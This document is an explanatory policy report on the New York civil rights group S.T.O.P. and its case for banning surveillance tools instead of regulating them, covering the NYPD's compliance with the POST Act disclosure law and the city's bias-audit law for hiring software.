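# The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.) and the case for banning surveillance technology instead of regulating it

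## What S.T.O.P. wants and why it prefers bans

The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.) is a nonprofit civil rights group in New York that campaigns and sues to end mass surveillance by local governments. Much of its work concerns the New York City Police Department (NYPD) and tools such as drones, location tracking and facial recognition, which identifies people by comparing images of their faces with stored images. S.T.O.P. wants to get rid of these tools and supports rules as a step toward that goal, while many groups that share its concerns ask for rules on how the police use them. Three New York cases test this approach: a 2020 law that requires the police to disclose their surveillance tools, a 2021 law that requires bias audits of hiring software, and a campaign to ban facial recognition. S.T.O.P. says Mayor Zohran Mamdani endorsed one of the campaign's bills in November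 2026.

Albert Fox Cahn founded S.T.O.P. in January 2019. He had been the only lawyer at the New York chapter of the Council on American-Islamic Relations, a Muslim civil rights organisation. According to Ashoka, a network that supports social entrepreneurs, he came to see warrantless surveillance as the greatest threat to the community he served there. In *S.T.O.P*, an early profile on the nonprofit listings site Idealist, the group said it focused on local surveillance because campaigners had concentrated on federal agencies while the NYPD bought the same tools with a small fraction of the oversight. Michelle Dahl, a civil rights lawyer, has been executive director since October 2025. In *Introducing our new Executive Director!*, Dahl (2025) told supporters that Cahn would stay on as a board member and "founder-in-residence".

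The group combines lawsuits, lobbying and public education. Its staff lawyers work with large New York firms, at no cost to clients. One federal class action, which Cahn helped file in 2018 before S.T.O.P. existed, challenged the NYPD's practice of making arrestees remove hijabs, turbans and other religious head coverings for mugshots. The department ended the practice in November 2020. S.T.O.P.'s *2020 Annual Report* (2021) connects the case to the wider campaign because those mugshots fed the police facial recognition database. S.T.O.P. also sues for records under the state's Freedom of Information Law, which is how it learned that the NYPD had used facial recognition more than 22,000 times in three years. It then takes figures like this to legislators. It reported that its privacy training, for groups such as domestic violence survivors and sex workers, reached more than 5,000 New Yorkers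 in 2020.

### The stated goal

S.T.O.P. appears not to have published a "theory of change", a nonprofit's account of how its actions will achieve its goal. Readers have to infer the group's reasoning from its testimony, press releases and reports, and above all from the short mission and vision statement in *About Us*. There it describes itself as "working to abolish local governments' systems of mass surveillance".

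That wording covers neither federal agencies nor private companies, although S.T.O.P. has also campaigned against landlords' and shops' use of facial recognition. The statement also does not define mass surveillance, so it is unclear whether a detective's search for a single suspect's face would count. The group's campaign for a citywide ban on government use of biometric surveillance (identification by the face or other bodily traits) suggests that it would. S.T.O.P. hopes to make New York a model of how to "harness novel technologies without adversely impacting marginalized communities", and does not present itself as an opponent of new technology in general. It wants the communities under surveillance to lead the campaign.

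S.T.O.P. believes in "radical changes where possible and incremental gains where necessary". It supports interim measures, including more transparency and accountability in government, "when pursued with the aim of abolishing systems of mass surveillance". Read literally, this condition would allow S.T.O.P. to back a disclosure bill as a step towards a ban and to oppose a nearly identical bill whose sponsors meant it to be permanent. But only the campaigners hold that aim. Once a council has passed the bill, nothing in the text obliges anyone to go further, and the police are free to treat disclosure as sufficient.

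### How the goal changed

S.T.O.P.'s stated aim was at first regulation rather than abolition. Idealist's *Surveillance Technology Oversight Project*, a profile from the group's first year or so, described it as "fighting for effective regulations of local and state police surveillance". In its *Launch Plan*, S.T.O.P. sought to make New York State "a model of surveillance oversight" and wrote of balancing privacy and security.

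The phrase about effective regulations still appeared in the summer of 2020, in the notice for a joint online event, RadTech's *Spying on Activists and Policing Protest*, which EFF's *STOP x RadTech* (2020) lists for 1 July. By April 2021 the language had changed. In its annual report, S.T.O.P. called transparency a first step "toward ending mass surveillance in New York", and in the accompanying letter, *Announcing our 2020 Annual Report!* (2021), it promised to "end government facial recognition". On its homepage in March 2022, S.T.O.P. said it worked "to abolish broken and biased spy tools".

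S.T.O.P. changed its stated goal from regulating surveillance to ending it between July 2020 and April 2021, and it was using the word "abolish" by March 2022. It does not explain the change in any of these documents, and the change was not complete. A February 2021 press release still described the group as fighting "excessive" surveillance, which implies that some amount is acceptable. The March 2022 homepage also promised policies that "balance new technologies and age-old rights", a line that was still on the homepage in 2026.

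The group's legislative priorities may be better evidence than its slogans. In March 2022 its homepage listed two: the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act, the police disclosure law, and an electronic privacy bill. The two on its 2026 homepage are campaigns to ban facial recognition and geolocation tracking. But S.T.O.P. was already seeking bans on particular tools at about the time its general language changed. Its report on 2020 listed bills to ban police drones, unofficial DNA databases and facial recognition on body cameras.

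### The argument for bans

Pieced together from these and other documents, the reasoning runs in four steps. S.T.O.P. states some of them outright and leaves others to inference.

1. Surveillance falls hardest on people who already face discrimination. S.T.O.P. states this in its mission, naming Muslim Americans, immigrants, LGBTQ+ people, Indigenous peoples and communities of color. In Brooklyn Org's *S.T.O.P*, a profile by a local foundation, Cahn calls surveillance technology "a force multiplier for injustice".
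2. Agencies evade the rules that legislators set for them. S.T.O.P. states this about the NYPD and the POST Act. In an interview with EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, it said that the department "regularly violates" the Act. The extension to other agencies, and to rules on use as well as disclosure, is inferred.
3. Official approval makes a tool seem legitimate, and so harder to remove. This step is inferred. It would explain why S.T.O.P. supports accountability rules only on condition that they lead to abolition.
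4. Disclosure helps the public to demand bans. S.T.O.P. states this in its 2020 report, where it credits the POST Act with "equipping advocates with the data needed to outlaw these tools".

If all four are true, a rule that lets police keep the tool does a poor job of protecting the people most at risk, and is useful mainly for what it reveals.

The claim that police evade regulation supports a ban only if bans are harder to evade. In February 2021, Cahn complained that the NYPD had published draft policies that "hide almost everything". He wanted the law enforced, saying it was "not enough to just pass a law" if nobody made sure that the police obeyed it. Someone who agreed with him could still conclude that New York needs a stronger regulator. S.T.O.P. does not spell out why bans would be harder to evade, but one plausible reason is that an outsider can catch a breach of a ban by finding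 out that the police ran a search, whereas catching a breach of a limit on use also requires finding out why they ran it.

Even so, DeGroff and Cahn (2021) found that most facial recognition bans let police use a match that a business or another agency gives them. They warned that growing private use could make police rely on the technology more than they did before the bans. Their paper, *New CCOPS on the Beat*, reviewed local surveillance laws across the United States. S.T.O.P. published it with a disclaimer that it was not the group's opinion.

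The idea that approval confers legitimacy comes from a wider literature on abolishing the police. *An Abolitionist Horizon for (Police) Reform*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that scholars of reform remain fixated on repairing the police and restoring their legitimacy, so debate centres on how to govern policing and neglects how much of it there should be. Supporters of the POST Act, S.T.O.P.'s flagship law, made a similar factual claim but saw the effect as a benefit. A petition on the campaigning site MoveOn urged the City Council to pass the bill because civilian oversight "enhances the public's trust in police departments". If that is right, the Act may have made surveillance easier to defend.

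S.T.O.P. may not worry much about this. In its 2020 report, it said it would ultimately push for a civilian privacy commission like the one in Oakland, California, with full power to deny the police surveillance tools. Such a commission could also approve them.

When S.T.O.P. began to rely on disclosure, it was unclear whether disclosure leads to bans. DeGroff and Cahn observed that surveillance ordinances "require secondary action by the public to have their desired effect", and that this takes sustained work by civil society groups. Some agencies had responded to the ordinances with boilerplate that gave these groups little useful information. DeGroff and Cahn ended their paper by calling for research into whether transparency reduces surveillance at all.

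### Six rules for one search

Suppose a detective has a picture of a suspect from a shop's security camera. Software compares the face with mugshots in a police database and returns a list of likely matches. The next step depends on the kind of rule the city or state has adopted.

| Rule | What happens to the search |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | The detective runs it. The police must tell the public what software they have, how they use it and with whom they share the data. |
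| Audit | The detective runs it. A tester measures how often the software picks the wrong person, and whether some groups suffer more errors than others. |
| Council approval | The detective runs it only if elected officials have voted to let the police acquire the software. |
| Limits on use | The detective runs it only if the case meets conditions in the law, such as a warrant. |
| Moratorium | The detective cannot run it until a set date, or until a stated condition is met. |
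| Ban | The detective cannot run it, however accurate the software, and the rule has no end date. |

In 2020, New York City passed the POST Act, which requires its police to disclose their surveillance tools. S.T.O.P. led a coalition of more than 100 organisations that supported the act. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, lists itself, the New York Civil Liberties Union and the Legal Aid Society among the other campaigners. The best reason for such a law is that people cannot object to a tool they have never heard of. According to Ashoka, the NYPD had been able to buy equipment with federal money or donations without the city government's knowledge. A disclosure law also requires little of the police, so it is easier to pass than the other rules, but it does not restrict the detective's search.

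Audits appeal to legislators who suspect that the software is biased but do not want to forbid it. In 2019 the Policing Project, a research centre, surveyed facial recognition bills, including one from New Jersey Assembly members Conaway and Zwicker that would have required the attorney general to commission independent tests of common systems. An officer looking at a list of matches cannot see the error rate, which can vary widely by race. DeGroff and Cahn cite press coverage of a federal study in which most commercial systems misidentified African-American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times more often than white ones.

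But testing facial recognition software doesn't show how the police use it. PBS's *Communities come face-to-face with the growing power of facial recognition technology* recounts that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran Amazon's software on members of Congress and got 28 false matches. Amazon replied that the errors disappeared at its recommended confidence threshold, the minimum certainty required for a match. One police department trying out the software admitted that it set no threshold.

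The ACLU itself prefers council approval for surveillance tools in general. Its model law, Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS), dates from 2016, and EFF has supported it since that year. Before acquiring a tool, the police must explain how it works and what they plan to do with it, and elected officials then vote after a public hearing. Chad Marlow, who ran the ACLU's effort, told PBS that a general procedure saves campaigners from playing "whack-a-mole" with each new device. Councils can allow a tool or ban it. In December 2020, after debate at three meetings of the city's privacy commission, Oakland's council allowed police drones with restricted capabilities and no city funding. At the same meeting it banned police use of biometric surveillance and of predictive policing, software that forecasts crime. New York's POST Act doesn't give the city council a vote on whether police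 can acquire a tool.

Washington State regulates searches in more detail. Under its law, as DeGroff and Cahn describe it, police need a warrant, may not search from a sketch, and may not treat a match as the sole basis for probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. Our detective would therefore need other evidence to arrest anyone on the list. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued for this kind of rule to PBS. He said that facial recognition can find suspects and missing children, and that legislators can require a minimum accuracy and decide separately whether police should be watching protesters at all. In his view, banning the technology gives up its good uses out of fear of a surveillance state that does not yet exist.

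People who disagree about the final policy can still support a moratorium. In 2019 the ACLU and some 60 other groups asked Congress to suspend the use of facial recognition in law enforcement and immigration enforcement until it had fully debated which practices to allow. A year later Amazon stopped selling its software to the police for a year, and Law360 reported that the company hoped to give Congress time to regulate. A moratorium stops searches while lawmakers deliberate, and those who want the technology back have to persuade them to act. If the moratorium has a fixed end date, they don't have to persuade anyone, because it lapses if lawmakers do nothing.

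San Francisco passed the first city ban on police use of facial recognition in 2019. S.T.O.P. favours bans for government and, in many settings, for private users as well. Other groups agree, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center, whose Jeramie Scott said in Common Dreams (2021) that "the only responsible step" for corporations was to stop using the technology. The best reason for a ban is that making the software more accurate does not remove the harm. Audits and thresholds reduce wrong matches, but software that never made a mistake could still identify everyone at a protest or outside a mosque. If Cahn is right that the technology is a force multiplier, better software makes matters worse when a discriminatory department uses it.

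The drawback of a ban is that our detective may never identify the suspect. Castro thinks a city can avoid this by allowing the detective's search and forbidding the scan of the protest. Because of its experience with the NYPD, S.T.O.P. doubts that a police department would follow that rule.

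## The POST Act: what a disclosure law achieved with the New York police

The POST Act is a good test of S.T.O.P.'s doubts about the police because it requires little of them and the city's inspector general for the police has reported on their response.

### What the Act requires

The City Council passed the Act in June 2020, three years after it was introduced. Police officials had argued that disclosure would help criminals. The Act passed after the killing of George Floyd in Minneapolis increased support for police reform, according to *Above the Law?* (Manis and Cahn, 2021), a S.T.O.P. report on the Act's first year.

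The Act covers equipment and software that the police use to collect or process audio, video, location, biometric or similar information. For each such technology they must publish an impact and use policy. The New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI’s Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD Issues Report* (2022) lists the ten things it must cover:

- what the technology can do
- the rules for using it, including whether officers need a court's permission
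- safeguards against unauthorised access to the data
- how long the police keep the data and how they use it
- whether members of the public can get the data
- which outside bodies can get it
- what training officers need
- how the police check that officers follow the policy
- any tests of health and safety effects
- any disparate impact of the policy, meaning a heavier effect on a group that the city's human rights law protects

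For a new tool, the process runs as follows.

1. At least 90 days before using the tool, the police publish a draft policy. For tools they already had in 2020, they got 180 days to do so.
2. The public has 45 days to comment. The police commissioner must consider the comments but need not publish them.
3. The police publish the final policy within another 45 days.
4. If they later enhance the tool or find a new use for it, they publish an addendum, with no comment period.
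5. Every year the Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD), part of the Department of Investigation, audits whether the police follow their policies and recommends changes.

Nobody outside the police can forbid a tool at any of these steps, and the police can refuse the inspector general's recommendations. When OIG-NYPD compared the Act with surveillance laws elsewhere, New York was the only place that required neither community input nor a decision by legislators on which tools the police use. In *A look at how the NYPD built its surveillance system*, Aronczyk (2026) still wrote that the city had adopted its systems without the public oversight that cities usually require.

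The Tenth Amendment Center (2020), a member of the coalition behind the Act, blamed the city charter, which it said prevents the Council from controlling the NYPD directly. Chad Marlow of the ACLU said the bill would instead give campaigners "everything we need to politically pressure the Mayor", who could then make the police stop using a tool.

### What Cahn said the Act was for

In December 2019, Cahn assured the Council that the Act "does not prohibit the NYPD from using new surveillance tools" (*Statement of Albert Fox Cahn, Esq*, 2019). He called it a delicate balance between oversight and the secrecy that police operations need. He also quoted a presidential task force that recommended transparency as a way to build "public trust and legitimacy". This fits poorly with the inferred third step of S.T.O.P.'s reasoning, that legitimacy makes a tool harder to remove. Either Cahn did not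 yet hold that view or he left it out when he needed votes.

He was blunter when the Act was enacted, tweeting, "Once we learn what tools the #NYPD uses, we can ban them." The tweet does not contradict his testimony, since the Act itself forbade nothing, but a council member could have voted for the Act because of the testimony and objected to the tweet.

About a week after the vote, Cahn's *NYPD Transparency Is Just The Start!* called the Act an "indispensable first step" and asked supporters to press the state legislature for limits at once. "We don't need to see the POST Act reports", he wrote, to know that the police could not be trusted with facial recognition, drones or geofence warrants, which demand location data on everyone in an area. If so, the Act was not an indispensable step against the tools that S.T.O.P. most wanted to stop.

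### What the police published

The police published 36 draft policies on 11 January 2021, within the deadline. They received 7,819 comments and marked 95% of them as potential spam. Many of those may have come from Amnesty International members, who reportedly sent about 7,000 comments on facial recognition alone. Three police lawyers reviewed the comments. Some commenters objected to the drafts' statements that certain tools did not use artificial intelligence. In response, the police deleted the statements without saying whether the tools used it.

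Manis and Cahn compared the drafts with the final policies of April 2021 and found few substantive changes. For most technologies, the only new rule on use was that officers must have "legitimate law enforcement purposes". All but two policies omitted the names of the tools' suppliers, information that Seattle's police had disclosed. Manis and Cahn urged the Council to use its oversight powers and urged others to consider suing, so at this stage S.T.O.P. was still trying to make the disclosure law work.

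S.T.O.P.'s campaign page, *Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act*, lists only three of the 36 policies as containing previously undisclosed information. They cover cryptocurrency analysis, devices that locate people by Wi-Fi, and "internet attribution management infrastructure". S.T.O.P. has an interest in a low count, but the inspector general also found much of the policies' text generic.

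In a 2022 report, the inspector general concluded that the police had "largely complied" in issuing the policies, because they had met the deadlines and addressed all ten subjects. But the policies were worded so generally that the inspector general could not test whether officers were following them, and had to abandon the audit that the Act requires. S.T.O.P. overstates these findings when it says the report found that the police "failed to comply with the law's reporting requirements".

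The inspector general's clearest legal objection was to grouping, the practice of covering several technologies with one policy. Grouping allowed the police to introduce a new tool under an existing policy without telling anyone, which the inspector general considered contrary to the Act's intent. On most other points, the report faulted the Act because it required too little. For instance, the police had to discuss the disparate impact of each policy but not of the technology itself, and only five of the 36 policies discussed the technology's disparate impact. S.T.O.P. (2024) was more accurate about the inspector general's next report, which it said showed a "failure to fully comply".

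### Robots and drones

That next report, the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI’s Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024), came out in May and covered five devices that the police had introduced in 2023. The police had written no new policy for any of them. For four, including a patrol robot and a GPS tag that officers can attach to a moving car, they wrote addenda to existing policies. The inspector general accepted that addenda were the right form but found the contents incomplete. The Brennan Center's *NYPD Continues to Dodge Surveillance Transparency Laws* (2024) points out that internal police rules put limits on the GPS tags that the published policy left out. Publishing those limits might have reassured people.

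The fifth device was Digidog, a four-legged robot that the police had placed under their policy on "situational awareness cameras". The models they bought in 2023 could map their surroundings in three dimensions, test the air for chemicals and move objects, but the police mentioned none of these abilities in the addendum to the camera policy.

The police maintained that they were obeying the law. They told the inspector general that many of their tools did the same job and that the Act did not require an inventory. At a Council hearing in December 2023, they said that a separate policy for each type of hardware was "not required by the POST Act". They were partly right, though it is hard to justify treating a walking robot as a type of camera. The inspector general agreed that a new device does not need its own policy if an existing one already describes everything it can do, and acknowledged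 that the Act does not clearly distinguish an enhancement from a new technology.

In December 2024 the inspector general reported on police drones, in the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI’s Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2024). The police had about 100 drones and had reportedly flown more than 4,000 missions in a year. The published policy required one specialist unit to operate and supervise every flight, but several other units, including the transit and counterterrorism units, ran their own programmes without it. The policy also did not mention autonomous flight or an attachment for breaking windows. Because the police provided flight records only for the transit unit, the inspector general could not assess whether flights complied with the policy.

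This looks like a stronger example of evasion than the boilerplate, since the police wrote the rule themselves and then ignored it. But under a disclosure law, the police can fix a breach of their own policy by rewriting the policy. The inspector general's first recommendation was to update it to say that other units flew drones. In a letter to city leaders, the NYPD (2025) accepted this and the nine other recommendations, all of which concerned the text of the policy.

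The New York police became more cooperative in general over time. They rejected 14 of the 15 recommendations (93%) in the 2022 report, but the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI’s Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2025) records that they accepted five of the seven made in May 2024. They rejected the other two because the POST Act did not explicitly require them.

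### The 2025 amendments

Complaints at a Council hearing in February 2025 were much the same as in 2022. A speaker in citymeetings.nyc's *recent reports and ongoing challenges in nypds compliance with the post act* (2025) listed vague policies, missing details on who could see the data, and the grouping of technologies. That April, the Council passed amendments in two bills that S.T.O.P. had campaigned for. S.T.O.P. says the bills put nine of the inspector general's recommendations into effect. The police must now publish a policy for every new and distinct surveillance technology.

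The best evidence of the law's effect is in the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI’s Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2026). In February 2026 the police updated all their policies and moved Digidog to a policy on remote-controlled robots. Of the 15 recommendations from 2022, the police had by then carried out six in full and still rejected only three. They also began to address the disparate impact of the technologies themselves, one of the two things they had refused to do in 2024.

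The amendments may not be solely responsible, because the police had agreed in August 2024 to write a separate Digidog policy. But they had not published one by the end of that year.

Checks on how officers use the tools improved less. In 2024 the inspector general recommended that the police monitor whether officers used each technology as its policy described. The police refused, and the 2026 report does not list this recommendation among those newly implemented. The police have agreed in principle to audit their facial recognition unit periodically, but had not fully implemented this by the time of the report.

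### Did disclosure lead to bans?

New York appears not to have banned any tool because of a disclosure under the Act. The city came closest in April 2021, when it withdrew the first Digidog after a public backlash and the mayor's office called it "creepy, alienating". This was the kind of pressure on the mayor that Marlow had in mind. But the backlash came after the police had deployed the robot, and their policy did not disclose its unusual mobility or its safety risks. The police bought two more Digidogs two years later, under a new mayor.

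The Act can more plausibly be credited with a small restriction on facial recognition. According to Manis and Cahn, the police used to alter photographs to get a match and had no policy restricting this. In 2022, as part of an audit that the Act requires, the inspector general recommended written guidelines. The police at first refused but have now issued them. The guidelines govern conduct as well as paperwork, though the police wrote them themselves.

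The police also changed how they add, renew and remove names in their gang database after a 2023 investigation by the inspector general. The Act deserves little credit for exposing the database, which advocates and journalists had done in 2017, or for S.T.O.P.'s count of facial recognition searches, which came from a records lawsuit.

One explanation for this record is that the law was weak. The Brennan Center argued in 2024 that police refusal had left it "toothless" and that the Council should amend it. Police in other cities disclose far more. Seattle's report on licence plate readers alone runs to 353 pages. In 2026, once the Act plainly required separate policies, the New York police wrote them. This supports the explanation as far as disclosure is concerned, and counts against the broad claim that the police will evade any rule.

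The other explanation is that disclosure cannot restrain the police, even when they do it well. The drone case supports this, and so does that of Trevis Williams. The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* describes how police arrested him in April 2025 after using facial recognition, although he says he is eight inches taller than the man they were looking for. The department's facial recognition policy had been public for four years. A fuller policy might have helped his lawyer, but it would not have required a detective to check his height.

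The weakness of the law explains the poor documents but probably not the absence of bans, because even a perfect policy would have left the decision with the police and the mayor. This does not show that New York needed a ban, since the city never tried requiring a Council vote on each tool, as in Oakland. If the Tenth Amendment Center is right about the charter, New York's Council may not have had the power to require that vote. The same limit could also be an obstacle to a ban passed by the Council, which may be one reason Cahn turned to the state legislature so quickly.

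## Algorithm guidelines and bias audits: the city task force and the hiring-software law

S.T.O.P. has also campaigned on software that private employers use, with less absolute demands than it makes of the police. Before that campaign, Cahn had watched the city try to write rules for its own algorithms and, in his view, fail.

### The task force

In 2017 the City Council created the Automated Decision Systems Task Force to recommend rules for the software that helps city agencies make decisions, such as which school a child attends. A much stricter first version of the bill would have let the city use only open-source systems, whose code anyone can inspect. Cahn attended task force meetings in place of his boss at the Muslim civil rights group where he then worked, until he left in January 2019 to found S.T.O.P. He described the experience in Fast Company's *The first effort to regulate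 AI was a spectacular failure*.

The members could not agree on what an automated decision system was. City officials warned that a broad definition would cover every calculator and spreadsheet, and proposed to include only algorithms and advanced machine learning. Cahn thought this would miss some of the most powerful systems, which ran on Excel or simple scripts. The members wanted to know which systems the city used and how well they worked. According to Cahn, officials stalled and by the spring of 2019 refused outright to tell them, although the city had performance data on dozens of systems. Eight of the final report's 36 pages contained recommendations.

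Cahn had left before the outright refusals and learned of them from people who stayed. But another member, the New York University computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich, told the Council a year later that the city had not acted on the task force's recommendations about educating the public (*Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich before New York City Council Committee on Technology*, 2020). In 2023 the State Comptroller found that the city still lacked "an effective AI governance framework" (City & State, 2023). The city now publishes an annual list of its algorithmic tools, which provides more information than the task force received. However, agencies decide what to report, a weakness the Comptroller raised in a later audit covered by City & State (2026).

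Cahn blamed officials for withholding the data and wrote that a thorough study of government AI was more urgent than ever. He did not conclude that the city should stop using algorithms.

### Two letters about one bill

In early 2020, Laurie Cumbo, the Council's majority leader, sponsored Int. 1894, a bill to require bias audits of commercial hiring software before it could be sold. A bias audit tests whether a tool's results differ between groups such as sexes or races.

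That November, S.T.O.P. and 11 other groups, including the New York Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, told Cumbo they could not support the bill as drafted. In their letter, S.T.O.P.'s *Int. 1894-2020* (2020), they asked for independent auditors and for data from employers as well as software vendors, because a tool's effect depends on who applies for the job. They wanted penalties for selling or using a biased tool. They also wanted workers to have the right to sue, and feared that without it the law would be "little more than a dead letter". Finally, they asked that the city's human rights commission keep a public "banned list" of tools that auditors had found biased in the previous year, so the city could ban a product only after it had failed an audit.

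In April 2021 S.T.O.P. signed a second letter, *Letter to Council Member Cumbo on Amending Intro 1894-2020*, which called the bill a "rubber stamp" and asked for a complete moratorium "in lieu of" the audits. The letter repeated many of the earlier objections and added that there was "no consensus on what an effective bias audit would look like" and that no audit would prevent every harm. This new objection is a reason to distrust any audit law, including the one S.T.O.P. had asked for five months earlier. Even so, the signatories listed things that an audit should include.

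The change of position partly reflects a change in who signed, since only four of the original 12 groups signed again: S.T.O.P., the AI Now Institute, BetaNYC and the National Employment Law Project. The others may still have preferred stronger audits, or may not have been asked. But S.T.O.P. itself did change its request, at about the time it began to describe its general aim as ending surveillance.

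Yet the moratorium was to last only "until a viable regulatory structure can be developed", and the signatories wrote that New Yorkers deserved "better regulation" of these tools. They did not call for abolition. They also did not say what would make a structure viable or who would decide, so the moratorium could have ended within months or lasted indefinitely.

### What Local Law 144 requires

The Council passed the bill as Local Law 144 in late 2021, without a moratorium. The law required employers, instead of vendors, to arrange an audit. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023.

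According to DCWP's official guide, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an independent auditor must have tested an employer's tool within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The employer must also notify applicants who live in the city at least 10 business days before using the tool on them. Employers who break these rules face fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

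The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under DCWP's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. A company that gives the software's score and an interview equal weight could therefore argue that the law does not apply, even if another company using the same software needs an audit.

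The law includes some of the requests in the 2020 letter but leaves out most of those that would have set penalties for biased tools.

| Request in November 2020 | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|
| Independent auditors | Yes |
| Coverage of city agencies' own hiring | Yes |
| Data from the employer using the tool | Partly: employers can pool data, and a first-time user can rely on other employers' data |
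| A broad definition of hiring tools | No |
| Tests for accessibility and for less discriminatory alternatives | No |
| Penalties for using a biased tool | No |
| A right to sue under the law | No |
| A public list of biased tools | No, and no central collection of audits |

### How an impact ratio works

The main result of an audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 50 of the men and 45 of the women. The selection rate is 0.50 for men and 0.45 for women. The women's impact ratio is their rate divided by that of the most-selected group:

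0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.90

Federal regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The women's ratio is above 0.80. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and DCWP confirms that the law requires no action after a bad result. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

Now suppose that another 40 people applied without stating their sex. The employer must publish how many there were, but the auditor leaves them out of the ratio. If all 40 were women and the software rejected every one, the women's selection rate would be 45 ÷ 140, or 0.32, and their impact ratio 0.64. If it advanced all 40, the impact ratio would be 1.21. Neither extreme is likely, but a published ratio of 0.90 does not rule out a serious disparity.

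When a tool gives each applicant a score instead of a yes or no, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If equal numbers of men and women apply, women could make up half of the people above the median and almost none of the top tenth. The two groups' shares would be equal, giving a ratio of 1, even if the employer interviewed only the top tenth.

The required audit doesn't cover age or disability, and auditors can leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. It also doesn't test whether the software can identify good employees. A program that tossed a coin for each applicant would be useless but have an impact ratio close to 1. Stoyanovich, who strongly supported the bill, described software that judges candidates by their body language on video as, at best, "an elaborate random number generator". She had asked the Council to make auditors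 check whether a tool performed better than a coin flip.

### What happened after 2023

Very few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, for up to 30 minutes each, as a motivated applicant might. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it is weak evidence about low-wage work. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for longer and found 116 audits from the law's first 16 months, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500.

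These counts do not establish how many employers broke the law, because an employer with no audit on its website may not use such software, or may have decided that its software falls outside the definition. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether an employer is breaking the law or is exempt from it. Of the 26 employers that replied when contacted, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used these tools elsewhere but, to comply with the law, not for New York jobs, so the audit requirement had much the same effect on it as a ban.

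For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, many of whom sold audits or related services, and concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition so far that most companies considered their tools exempt. Several of the auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. These interviewees had a commercial interest in a stricter law, and some of the researchers had submitted comments on DCWP's draft rules. Still, a company has a reason to hide a bad result, because a rejected applicant could use it in a lawsuit. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for not complying at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost far more.

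This may be why the first published results looked so good. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.80. But auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. The auditors may have been wrong, or employers with bad results may not have published them.

Results were worse in the larger collection of audits, where Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.80. This is compatible with the earlier result because each audit reports many ratios and only one has to be below 0.80 for the audit to count. They also found that 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Using the same method as the example above, they calculated that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80 in the worst case. When they assumed that the missing applicants were distributed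 like the others, the figure fell to 28%.

The law allows auditors to use test data when there is too little historical data, and 16% of the reports did so. In some of these, the auditor had generated applicants' scores at random, so the results don't show how the software treats real people. Auditors can also get misleading results from real data. One told Groves and colleagues that an auditor acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

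DCWP did little to catch any of this. In December 2025 the State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Comptroller's audit. DCWP relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline never reached the department. DCWP had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. DCWP agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

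The rules seem not to have changed in 2026. In August, DCWP's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still carried the 2023 guidance. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect city employees, but does not amend Local Law 144.

Enforcement may improve. Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP's commissioner early in the year. He has more money and staff than his predecessors, and algorithmic decisions are among his early priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that his AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. If he pursues employers and audits remain rare, it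 will be harder to blame their rarity on lax enforcement.

JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* describes an amendment to New York State's Human Rights Law. If a practice falls more heavily on one group, employers must show that it is necessary for the business and that a less discriminatory one would not work. An audit with bad results could therefore help an applicant win a case, which gives employers another reason not to publish one.

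### The dispute over audits

In its 2021 letter, S.T.O.P. predicted that the bill would give software vendors "a veneer of due diligence, but nothing more". Gerchick and colleagues found some examples. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured the screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool. They did not study whether such claims persuaded employers to keep software they would otherwise have dropped.

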